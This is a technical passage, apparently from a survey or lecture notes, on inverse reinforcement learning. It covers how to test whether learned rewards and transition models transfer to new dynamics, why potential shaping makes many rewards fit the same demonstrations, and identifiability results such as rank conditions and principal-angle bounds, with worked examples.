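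*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) learns the reward without a transition model, estimating the soft action values directly by gradient descent. According to the paper, earlier methods with comparable theoretical guarantees had to learn a transition model explicitly. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps the two-level structure of Offline ML-IRL, in which the outer level searches for the reward and the inner level plans cautiously, but builds it on conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions.

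Economists have studied the same estimation problem for decades as *dynamic discrete choice*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that their standard model is equivalent to the soft-optimal model. In the economists' model, the agent always takes the best action, but each action also has a random payoff hidden from the observer. With the usual distribution for these payoffs, the agent's recorded behaviour is statistically identical to that of a soft-optimal expert. Economists therefore face the same difficulty with transition models, and Kang lists the need to estimate these models as one limitation of the classical methods.

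Learning a reward without a transition model prevents errors in estimated transitions from distorting the reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* mentions planning after a change in dynamics as a use for such a reward, if suitable assumptions identify it. But the agent still needs a transition model to plan, and if the target environment supplies no data, the agent may have only the expert's demonstrations to learn one from.

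## Testing transfer against the true optimal policy

To find out whether a reward and a transition model learned in one place are good enough for another, an experimenter needs a target for which they can work out the right answer. The full test has five steps:

1. Choose a target environment and fix its true reward $R$ and true dynamics $P_T$, keeping both from the agent.
2. Compute the optimal policy $\pi^{\star}$ for $R$ and $P_T$.
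3. Plan the transferred policy $\hat\pi$ using only the learned reward $\hat R$ and the learned dynamics $\hat P$.
4. Evaluate both policies under $R$ and $P_T$.
5. Report the difference in value, which is the transfer regret.

On a small map, a computer can do the evaluation exactly, because the value of a policy satisfies one linear equation per state:

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

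A map of 400 cells gives 400 equations in 400 unknowns. In larger environments, the experimenter has to find the reference policy by training and estimate both values from sample runs. The reference is then only the best policy training found, and the measured regret can be negative.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. The planner may use any information the agent would have in the target, such as a map of where the forest is. If it also uses $P_T$, the test measures only how well the reward transfers. If the experimenter uses regret in the target to choose settings such as the learning rate, the agent benefits from information it would not have in practice.

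Levine, Popović and Koltun used an early form of this test, the "expected value difference", in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). They scored each learned reward in the random environment where it was learned and in four new ones, and repeated every experiment eight times. The planner had the true dynamics, so the test measured only errors in the reward. In one task, the expert drove down a simulated highway as fast as possible, but never at more than twice the speed of traffic when close to a police vehicle. With discrete features, their method did only modestly better than earlier ones on the original highways, but much better on the new ones. Testing only on the original highways would have missed most of this difference. Levine and colleagues concluded that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward but tied it to the wrong features. *Inverse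 Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) applied the same measure in a new world without demonstrations.

### When nobody knows the true reward

These tests were possible because the experimenters had written the reward themselves. In real applications, people usually use IRL because nobody can write the reward down, and without the true reward they can't compute the optimal policy or compare policies by their value.

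*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) had no true optimal policy to test against when it predicted the paths of pedestrians in 92 videos of two outdoor scenes. It instead measured how probable a recorded path was under the learned policy, and how far that path lay from 5,000 paths sampled from the policy. The paper describes this as a proxy, since we observe only one of the many paths a pedestrian might have taken. Both scores measure how closely the predictions resemble what people did, but not how much worse off a pedestrian would be on the predicted path.

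Recent field studies have the same limitation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without demonstrations from either American city, and scored them on success and realism. The adapted policies clearly outperformed the unadapted ones, but these scores don't measure how far a policy is from optimal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, discusses a model of Shanghai taxi drivers that its developers tested on destinations excluded from training. According to the review, success on new destinations does not prove that the reward would transfer to another city.

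The closest substitute for a true target is to hold out one source environment. The researcher learns the models from the other sources, plans for the one left out, and compares the plan with what the expert did there. Economists have done this with real policy changes. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, modelled how parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated the model without data from after the programme began, using differences in children's wages to learn how families respond to the cost of keeping a child in school. Their predictions of the subsidy's effects tracked those measured in a randomised experiment.

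Holding data out leaves less for fitting the final model. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, note that the practice is suboptimal from a Bayesian perspective, but justify it as protection against data mining, because a researcher who can see all the data may keep adjusting the model until it fits them.

A held-out environment can also be too similar to the others to expose a wrong reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states and two actions, where the true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. In the first environment, actions don't affect which state the agent moves to, so a soft-optimal expert chooses at random and any reward that depends only on the state fits, including the true reward with its sign reversed. In the second environment, one action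 in the first state raises the chance of staying there, say by one percentage point. The expert takes that action 49.8 per cent of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 50.2 per cent. A researcher who held out the second environment would need tens of thousands of visits to the first state to notice the mistake.

In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state, the expert does so about 66 per cent of the time and an agent with the reversed reward only about 36 per cent. A hold-out test is therefore informative only if the held-out environment differs from the others in ways that matter in the target.

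### The second satellite map

Herman and colleagues worked in simulation, so they had everything the full test requires. They transferred SERD's jointly estimated reward weights and terrain models to the second satellite image and computed a soft-optimal policy for it from these alone. They did the same with the models from causal entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL.

They drew demonstrations from the true model on the second map and calculated their average log-likelihood under each learned model, rather than reporting lost return. SERD scored best. Its advantage was statistically significant ($p<0.05$) when the learner had more than 12 demonstrations from the first map, whereas more than three had been enough in the test on the first map. The clearest evidence for transfer therefore comes from the larger data sets, although joint estimation had helped most with the smallest ones on the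 first map.

To see what this score measures, we need the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Herman and colleagues define the likelihood of a demonstration as a product of action and transition probabilities. If $\pi$ is the expert's policy on the new map, the expected log-likelihood of a new demonstration $\tau$ is

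$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\hat P(\tau)\big]=-H-\mathbb{E}\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)-\mathbb{E}\sum_t D\big(P_T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the true demonstrations, the randomness that even a perfect model could not predict. It differs from map to map, so scores on different maps are not comparable. The second term measures errors in the policy, and the third measures errors in the transition model. If the reported score follows this definition, SERD could have gained on the third term alone, by predicting the agent's slips more accurately, even if its policy was no better than those of the other methods.

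Herman and colleagues state some conclusions more strongly than others. They write that SERD did better on the second map "probably because it could more accurately estimate the model", and that more accurate models "can help to generate meaningful policies". But when they discuss related work, they write that in transfer to places without new demonstrations, "more accurate models will result in better policies".

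The experiment shows that jointly estimated models can predict expert behaviour better on a new map, but not that they always do or that the agent collects more reward as a result. The significance test covers random variation between sets of demonstrations, not differences between maps. Errors in the forest dynamics would scarcely matter on a map with hardly any forest, but a small error could decide which route the agent takes if the forest and open routes are almost equally good.

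A claim about target environments in general needs to be tested on a sample of them. The wind experiments in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used two, one with wind from a new direction and one with no wind but shifted controls. Levine and colleagues used four per repetition, and Villin and colleagues used 1,000.

### What the scores measure

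| Measure | What the experimenter needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in one target | The true reward and dynamics | All other targets |
| Worst-case regret over a set of targets | The true reward and the dynamics of every target | How common the bad targets are |
| Log-likelihood of demonstrations | Expert demonstrations in the target, for scoring only | What each mistake costs |
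| Divergence between policies | The expert's true policy in the target | What each mistake costs |

Worst-case regret suits an agent that may end up in any target in the set and must not fail badly in any of them. If an agent has a regret of 1 in each of 99 targets and 100 in the last, its worst-case regret is 100, while its average is about 2. Adding targets can raise the worst case but never lower it, so a worst case over ten targets is not comparable with one over a thousand.

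Log-likelihood and divergence are convenient because they don't require the true reward. But they can be very misleading about lost return, in both directions.

Suppose that two actions are equally good and that the reference policy takes each half the time. The transferred policy takes the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. The divergence is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61\text{ nats}$$

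This is a large divergence, but the agent loses no return, because it does not matter which action it takes.

Now suppose that one action costs 1,000 and the other costs nothing. The reference policy takes the costly action with probability 0.001 and the transferred policy with probability 0.01. The divergence is

$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.01}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.99}\approx 0.007\text{ nats}$$

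The expected loss is $(0.01-0.001)\times1000=9$ each time the agent faces the choice. The divergence is about 240 times smaller than in the first case, yet only this agent loses anything. An experimenter who ranked the two transferred policies by log-likelihood would choose the worse one.

The measures also give weight to different states. The log-likelihood of expert demonstrations depends on the states that the expert visits, while regret depends on those that the agent visits. If $V^{\star}$ and $Q^{\star}$ are the values under the optimal policy, then

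$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)=\sum_s d^{\hat\pi}_{P_T}(s)\Big[V^{\star}(s)-\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\star}(s,a)\Big]$$

where $d^{\hat\pi}_{P_T}(s)$ is the discounted number of times the transferred policy visits state $s$. Suppose that the agent takes a wrong turn into a swamp that the expert never enters, and then struggles there for hours. Regret includes the whole cost of the swamp. The demonstrations contain no decisions made there, so the log-likelihood reflects only the wrong turn.

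The accuracy of estimated values is also an unreliable substitute for regret. Hao and colleagues created their target by altering the clinical dynamics of the sepsis simulator, and knew the true reward and dynamics of both versions. They compared estimating source and target values sequentially with estimating them jointly. With the fewest expert records and the most nearly deterministic target policy, joint estimation reduced the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7 (92 per cent), but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168 (about 2 per cent).

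### Choosing the reference policy

In most of these experiments, both the expert and the policy that the agent plans with the learned models are soft-optimal. The reference policy then has to be soft-optimal too, with the same temperature. Otherwise the experimenter will mistake the expert's deliberate randomness for an error in the models.

For example, suppose two actions lead to the same state but one earns 3 more than the other, so their soft values differ by 3. At a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal agent with perfect models takes the worse action about 4.7 per cent of the time and loses about 0.14 per decision compared with a deterministic optimal policy. Over a hundred such decisions, without discounting, it loses about 14. The likelihood scores have a similar problem. If the experimenter scored demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert under a deterministic policy, a single action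 that this policy never takes would have zero probability and a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

Changing the reference also requires a change in the definition of value. If the experimenter compares two soft-optimal policies by ordinary return, the transferred one can come out ahead. A learner that doubles every reward, for instance, produces a policy that takes the best actions more often than the expert does. To make the soft-optimal policy the true optimum, the experimenter adds an entropy bonus to the value, as Villin and colleagues do. The regret then has a simple form. If $\tau$ now denotes the temperature and $\pi_{\text{soft}}$ the soft-optimal reference,

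$$\text{Soft regret}(\hat\pi)=\tau\sum_s d^{\hat\pi}_{P_T}(s)\,D\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{soft}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a more general version of this result. Regret therefore equals a divergence between the policies. This divergence takes the policies in the opposite order from the log-likelihood and weights each state by how often the agent visits it.

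In the worked case with two equally good actions and a temperature of 1, the agent's soft regret is 0.64, all of it from lost entropy bonus. In the other worked case, the expert takes an action that lowers return by 1,000 once in a thousand times, which implies a temperature of about 145. The agent loses 9 in ordinary return, but its soft regret is only about 2.0 because the entropy bonus for its extra randomness offsets about 7 of that loss. If the losses are real, such as injuries or money, the experimenter should also report the ordinary return of both policies.

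Levine and colleagues avoided the problem by making both policies deterministic, although many of their demonstrations came from a soft-optimal expert. They did this because scoring stochastic policies would have disadvantaged the methods in their comparison that did not assume such an expert. This is a fair way to compare rewards by the best behaviour they lead to, but it does not test how well an agent would predict the expert.

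### Controls

Even a correct regret figure is hard to interpret alone, because its size depends on the scale of the rewards. It helps to compare it with the regret of a copied policy. In the damaged-ant experiment, for example, the transferred reward closed about half the gap in score between copying the policy and training on the true reward. Copying can also do better than transfer, as it did against a reward learned from a single source in tests by Villin and colleagues.

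On a new map, the agent can't copy the expert cell by cell because the cells are different, so a copied policy has to choose actions from features of the surroundings. Kitani and colleagues used such a policy as a baseline. It predicted a pedestrian's next step from the features of the neighbouring cells and didn't plan further ahead. Their own method learned a reward and planned with it, and it predicted paths better than the baseline when both had the start and the destination.

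When an agent has transferred both a reward and a transition model, the experimenter also needs to know which of them causes the regret. This takes four planning runs in the same target environment, one for each combination of true or learned reward with true or learned transition model.

The forest example shows why all four are necessary. On the second map, the forest route takes 13.3 attempts on average and the open route takes 17.5. Each attempt carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that takes the open route has a regret of 4.2. Suppose learner A's transition model gives forest moves a success probability of 0.8, when the true probability is 0.3. Learner A has inferred an extra penalty of 1.1 for every attempt in the forest to explain the expert's detour on the first map. Learner B has inferred the same penalty, but has since replaced its transition model with smoothed counts, which give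 a success probability of 0.2.

| Reward used | Dynamics used | Regret of learner A | Regret of learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0 | 0 |
| Learned | True | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| True | Learned | 0 | 4.2 |
| Learned | Learned | 0 | 4.2 |

Learner A's two errors cancel out. It expects the forest route to take 5 attempts at a cost of 2.1 each, or 10.5 in total, so it correctly goes through the forest. An experimenter who ran only the last combination would conclude that both models were fine. But if someone later gave this agent the true dynamics, it would calculate a cost of 28 for the forest route and go around. For learner B, either error alone causes the whole loss, so correcting only one model would not help. The experimenter cannot divide the regret between the reward and the dynamics in either case.

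The first row is a check on the procedure. With both true models, the regret must be zero, apart from sampling error. If it is not, either the planner has failed to find the best policy or the experimenter has compared a soft-optimal policy with a deterministic one.

Herman and colleagues reported only the combination in the last row, and scored it by log-likelihood. Since they had the true reward and dynamics for the second map, they could have filled in the other rows by planning again. Planning with SERD's learned reward and the true dynamics would have shown how useful that reward is to an agent that already knows its new environment. Planning with the true reward and SERD's learned dynamics would have shown whether the transition model alone was good enough to plan with.

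## Which parts of a learned reward survive a change of dynamics

A learned reward can explain the source demonstrations perfectly and still lead to high regret in the target environment, even if the agent plans with the target's true dynamics. The demonstrations determine only some features of the reward, and the undetermined ones can start to matter when the dynamics change.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

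A soft-optimal expert's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state itself is. The formula used earlier to trace counting errors gives the reward in terms of the expert's policy $\pi$, the dynamics $P$ and the state values. Even a learner that knows $\pi$ and $P$ exactly can assign any value to each state, and the resulting reward will reproduce the expert's policy. On a map of 400 cells, the reward therefore has 400 free parameters.

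Any two rewards that fit in this way differ by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). A *potential* $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and the shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When the agent enters a state $s'$, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to its reward. One step later, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s')$, which the discount reduces to the same amount, so the two terms cancel. Over a whole trajectory only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the value of all policies by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

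Many IRL methods store one reward for each state and action, without the next state. In that form, the shaped reward is an average over the possible next states:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The source's transition probabilities are now part of the stored numbers, and they stay there when the agent moves.

If the expert always takes the best action, even more rewards fit, because the demonstrations show which action is best but not by how much. Metelli and colleagues work with the whole set of rewards that fit such an expert.

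### How shaping causes a loss

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. In state $s$, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, while action 2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to state Y. From X or Y, the agent takes one more step for no reward, and the task ends. Now suppose we shape the reward with a potential of 2 at Y and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
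| Action 1 in $s$ | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 in $s$ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Step from X | 0 | 0 |
| Step from Y | 0 | −2 |

In the source environment, action 1 is worth 1 under both rewards. Action 2 is worth 0 under the true reward and $1.8+0.9\times(-2)=0$ under the shaped one. Because these values match, a learner could not infer which reward the demonstrator was optimizing, however many demonstrations it had.

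In the target, action 2 leads to X instead of Y. The agent still expects 1.8 from action 2 but no longer expects a later deduction, so action 2 appears to be worth 1.8 and action 1 only 1. The agent takes action 2, receives no true reward and has a regret of 1.

The same calculation works for any pair of environments. Write $P_S$ for the source dynamics and $P_T$ for the target dynamics. The shaped reward equals a harmlessly shaped reward for the target plus an error:

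$$R'(s,a)=\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_T(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\Big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P_S(s'\mid s,a)-P_T(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Phi(s')$$

In the example, the error for action 2 is $0.9\times(2-0)=1.8$. The error is zero for any action whose outcomes are the same in both environments. It is also zero for all actions when the potential is the same in every state, since such a potential only adds a constant to every reward. Adding a constant is harmless under any dynamics, as long as the agent can't gain or avoid it by ending the task early.

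Storing a separate reward for each next state prevents the failure. The entry for taking action 2 and arriving in Y is 1.8, but the entry for taking action 2 and arriving in X is $0+0.9\times0-0=0$. In the target, the agent uses the second entry and correctly chooses action 1. The entries don't depend on transition probabilities, so the shaping cancels under any dynamics as long as the discount stays the same.

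The extra entries are hard to learn. In the source, action 2 never leads to X, so the demonstrations give no information about the reward for that transition. When an action has several outcomes in the source, the expert's policy depends only on their average reward, so the learner can raise the reward for one outcome if it lowers another to compensate. Skalse and Abate call such a change *S′-redistribution*. Including the next state in the reward therefore doesn't help a learner that fits an independent number to every combination of state, action and next state. The learner also needs an assumption that fills in the missing entries correctly.

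### Recovery up to a constant

A learned reward is safe under any dynamics only if the learner removes all the shaping except the harmless constant. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this is both necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to any set of transition models that includes all small variations around some model. After observing one expert on the 400-cell map, the learner still has to determine 399 numbers, which it can do by restricting the rewards it considers or by observing experts under different dynamics.

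The simplest restriction, which Amin and colleagues explored in 2017, is to let the reward depend only on the state. The shaped reward must then also be the same for every action, which is possible only if

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a')\,\Phi(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a,a'$$

On a grid where every move succeeds and the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell, this condition forces neighbouring cells to have the same potential. The potential is then the same across the whole map, so one expert determines the reward up to a constant. For this to hold in general, the differences between the actions' transition probabilities must span $|S|-1$ dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

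The restriction helps only if the expert's reward really does depend on the state alone. In the example above, a state-only learner would rule out the shaped reward, since it differs between the two actions in $s$. It would instead learn that X is worth about 1.11 more than Y on arrival. In the target, where both actions lead to X, the learned reward would make them equally good. That is correct if the expert wanted to reach X, but if the expert wanted to perform action 1 for its own sake, the agent may choose action 2 and lose a reward of 1. Both explanations fit the source demonstrations perfectly, so the learner cannot test its assumption in the source environment.

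### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues built the state-only restriction into *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), the method behind their maze and ant experiments. It trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's. The discriminator outputs the probability that a transition came from the expert:

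$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward estimate and $h$ acts as a potential. The method repeats three steps:

1. Let the current policy act in the source environment and record its transitions.
2. Adjust $g$ and $h$ so that the discriminator separates these transitions from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy using the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi$.

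If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can only guess, so $D=1/2$ and $f=\log\pi$. When each action has only one possible outcome, the soft-optimal model gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which $g=R$ and $h=V$ fit exactly. The learner discards $h$ and uses $g$ in the target environment.

This explains why Fu and colleagues' transfer worked only with a state-only reward. If $g$ can depend on the action, the shaping need not end up in $h$, and the shaped reward from the table is as good a solution as the true one.

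Their theoretical argument needed the source environment to be *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a counterexample with three states in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The middle state leads to itself and to each of its two neighbours with probability 1/3, and the agent can never leave either neighbour. This environment is decomposable because the middle state can reach all three states in one step, but their potentials need not be equal.

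They proposed a different condition, $\text{rank}(\mathbf P-I)=|S|-1$, where $\mathbf P$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. This condition also fails. In the two-state environment discussed earlier, where the agent moves to the first state with probability 0.75 whatever it does, $\mathbf P-I$ has the required rank of 1, yet the true reward with its sign reversed fits the expert's behaviour perfectly. The condition fails because identifying a state-only reward depends on how the outcomes of different actions differ, and $\mathbf P$ only describes how the expert moves on average. The proof also relies on letting the discount approach 1, but for any discount below 1 the matrix it starts from, $\gamma\mathbf P-I$, has full rank.

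In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that large environments almost always meet this rank condition. They model the unknown transition matrix as random and show that all but one of the singular values of $\mathbf P-I$ are then close to 1. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree. But meeting the condition does not guarantee transfer, so this result gives little assurance that a learned reward will transfer. A random matrix of this kind also lets the agent jump from almost any state to any other, unlike a map where it moves one cell at a time.

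The experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues are more informative than the theory. Others had reported that AIRL's rewards transfer badly, and the team suspected that the algorithm used to train the policy was the cause. They compared two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. They ran five tests, three on pairs of mazes, one on an ant with disabled legs and one on an ant with legs twice as long.

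Learning the reward with PPO and then training the target policy with SAC gave the best results in all five tests, close to those of SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. In the most complex maze, rewards from two different source mazes performed almost equally well. These results suggest that the training algorithms caused part of the gap between the transferred and the true reward in the original ant experiment.

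It is less clear why SAC fails. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that its entropy bonus adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the source dynamics. But their proof assumes an expert who ignores the bonus, and the extra term would cancel for a soft-optimal expert with the same temperature. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead attribute the failure to the high variance of SAC's updates in the source environment. The agents in these tests could practise in the target environment, so they did not need a transition model.

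### Two experts and the rank condition

Instead of assuming a state-only reward, a learner can observe experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. In the example with X and Y, suppose a second expert acts in an environment where action 2 leads to X. A soft-optimal expert there would take action 1 about 73 per cent of the time under the true reward but 31 per cent of the time under the shaped reward, so the learner can use the expert's behaviour to reject the shaped reward.

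Two environments may still be too few. A potential of 2 at both X and Y produces rewards of 2.8 for action 1, 1.8 for action 2, and −2 for the step from either state. These rewards fit both experts because each action is followed by the same −2 whether it leads to X or Y. In a third environment, where action 2 ends the task at once, the agent avoids the −2 and values action 2 at 1.8. Action 1 is still worth 1, so the agent wrongly chooses action 2 and again loses 1.

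Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity, and Rolland and colleagues gave an exact test for two experts in 2022. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies a number attached to each state to every action in that state. The columns of $E-\gamma P$ then generate all the shaping changes possible under dynamics $P$. Two experts with dynamics $P_1$ and $P_2$ determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

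$$\text{rank}\big(\big[E-\gamma P_1,\;\;E-\gamma P_2\big]\big)=2|S|-1$$

Each matrix contributes $|S|$ independent changes. The constant belongs to both, so the combined rank can't exceed $2|S|-1$. If the rank equals $2|S|-1$, the constant is the only change that neither expert rules out.

### A reward that almost fits

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used their two-state example to show that the condition guarantees little when the learner does not. Actions have no effect in the example's first environment. In the second, one action in the unrewarded state raises the chance of staying there from 0.25 to $0.25+\beta$.

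The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, so exact knowledge of both policies would determine the reward. But at $\beta=0.01$, the second expert's policy has a soft regret of only about 0.0001 under the reversed reward, so a learner with a realistic number of demonstrations would have no reason to reject that reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that planning with the reversed reward in a new environment causes a regret of about 4.81. This figure matches an environment where an agent in the unrewarded state can either stay there or move permanently to the rewarded state. The expert moves about 79 per cent of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward only about 4 per cent. Of the regret of 4.81, about 3.0 is lost reward and the rest is lost entropy bonus. In the transition model printed in the paper, the agent instead chooses in the rewarded state whether to stay,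 and the soft regret is about 1.1. In both cases the regret is thousands of times larger than the error in fitting the second expert.

### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of degree. The shaping changes possible under one transition model form a subspace of the space of rewards, like a plane through the origin. Two such subspaces can cross at a wide or narrow angle, which *principal angles* measure in several dimensions. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next, $\theta_2$, is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on.

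$\theta_1$ is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant. The rank condition holds exactly when $\theta_2$ is above zero. In the two-state example, $\theta_2$ is about 0.4 degrees at $\beta=0.01$ and about 36 degrees at $\beta=0.75$, the largest value possible.

Two environments can have very different transition probabilities and still have a small angle between their shaping subspaces. For example, if actions have no effect, an environment that leads to the first state with probability 0.75 and one that leads there with probability 0.25 have identical shaping subspaces, so an expert in the second environment would add no information about the reward.

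The main theorem concerns a reward under which each of two experts has a soft regret of at most $\hat\varepsilon$. The soft regret of planning with this reward is then at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

in any environment with the same states, actions and discount. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus, the discount and the size of the rewards.

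The proof can be pictured geometrically. Each expert confines the learned reward to a band around the true reward, and the band's width depends on how well the learned reward fits that expert. With two experts, the learned reward must lie where the bands overlap. The overlap is small if the bands cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they are nearly parallel. A reward at the far end of a long overlap can fit both experts well and still be very wrong.

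In the two-state example, the factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 11 at $\beta=0.75$ and about 98,000 at $\beta=0.01$. At small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times larger. The required number of demonstrations in the analysis grows with $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so the learner then needs sixteen times as many to keep the same guarantee. This is a strong reason to choose source environments well, as Villin and colleagues let their learner do.

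The bound is far too loose to predict the regret in a real task. For the usual entropy bonus, it includes the factor $\exp\big(2R_{\max}/(\tau(1-\gamma))\big)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ the temperature. With both equal to 1 and a discount of 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The factor grows as the temperature falls, because an expert who almost never takes the worse action reveals little about how much worse it is.

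A companion theorem covers a learner with only one source. Its regret in a target with dynamics $P_T$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_T=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_S,P_T)\right\}$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between source and target, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. Similar transition probabilities guarantee a small $\theta_{\max}$, so a reward from one source is reasonably safe in a target that differs only slightly. The learner can estimate the angles from estimated transition models, with an error that grows in proportion to the errors in those models.

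Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested these ideas on a 6×6 grid with wind. Two experts shared a reward, but one had wind from the north and the other from the east. Stronger wind made the angle $\theta_2$ between the two environments larger. They used ten random rewards and gave the learner between 1,000 and a million 100-step trajectories from each expert. As the theory predicts, more demonstrations and a larger angle brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced regret in both target environments. At small angles, the result depended heavily on the learner's initial guess.

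Even the smallest data set had 100,000 recorded decisions from each expert, for a task with only 144 combinations of state and action. The learner also used the true dynamics throughout, so the experiment tested only the reward.

### When transfer is impossible to guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2023) concluded that, within their framework, no learner can guarantee that a reward will transfer to different dynamics or a different discount. A learned reward does survive a change in where the agent starts, since shaping leaves the best action in each state unchanged. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they strengthened the result on dynamics. They measured the distance between rewards from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards as far apart as possible. If the target's dynamics differ from the source's at all,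 the rewards that fit the source behaviour include pairs at a distance of 1 in the target, whatever the true reward.

S′-redistribution shows how a tiny change in dynamics can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose that a forest move succeeds with probability 0.3 in the source and 0.31 in the target. Adding 7 to the reward for a success and subtracting 3 from the reward for a failure changes the average reward in the source by $0.3\times7-0.7\times3=0$, so the expert's behaviour stays the same. In the target, the average change is $0.31\times7-0.69\times3=0.1$. If the learner had instead added 7,000 and subtracted 3,000, its reward would fit the source equally well. But each attempt in the target would give the agent an average of 100 in spurious reward, so it would go to the forest and stay there.

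A change of discount causes a similar failure through potential shaping, even when the reward depends on the next state. In the example with X and Y, a potential of 20 at Y gives action 2 a reward of 18 and the following step a reward of −20. At the source's discount of 0.9, these cancel. At a discount of 0.8, action 2 appears to be worth $18-0.8\times20=2$, compared with 1 for action 1, so the agent again chooses wrongly. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

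The same arguments apply to a learner that stays in one environment but misunderstands it. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner interprets the demonstrations with slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong discount, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. They call the discount result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell which one an expert used.

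### Why the results do not conflict

The positive and negative results rest on different assumptions about the reward and the sources.

| What the reward may depend on | Sources | Guarantee under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| State, action and next state, without limit on size | One | None, even for a tiny change |
| State and action, with limited size | One | Loss limited by $\theta_{\max}$ between source and target |
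| State only | One, if its actions differ enough | Exact |
| State and action | Two that meet the rank condition, with known policies | Exact |
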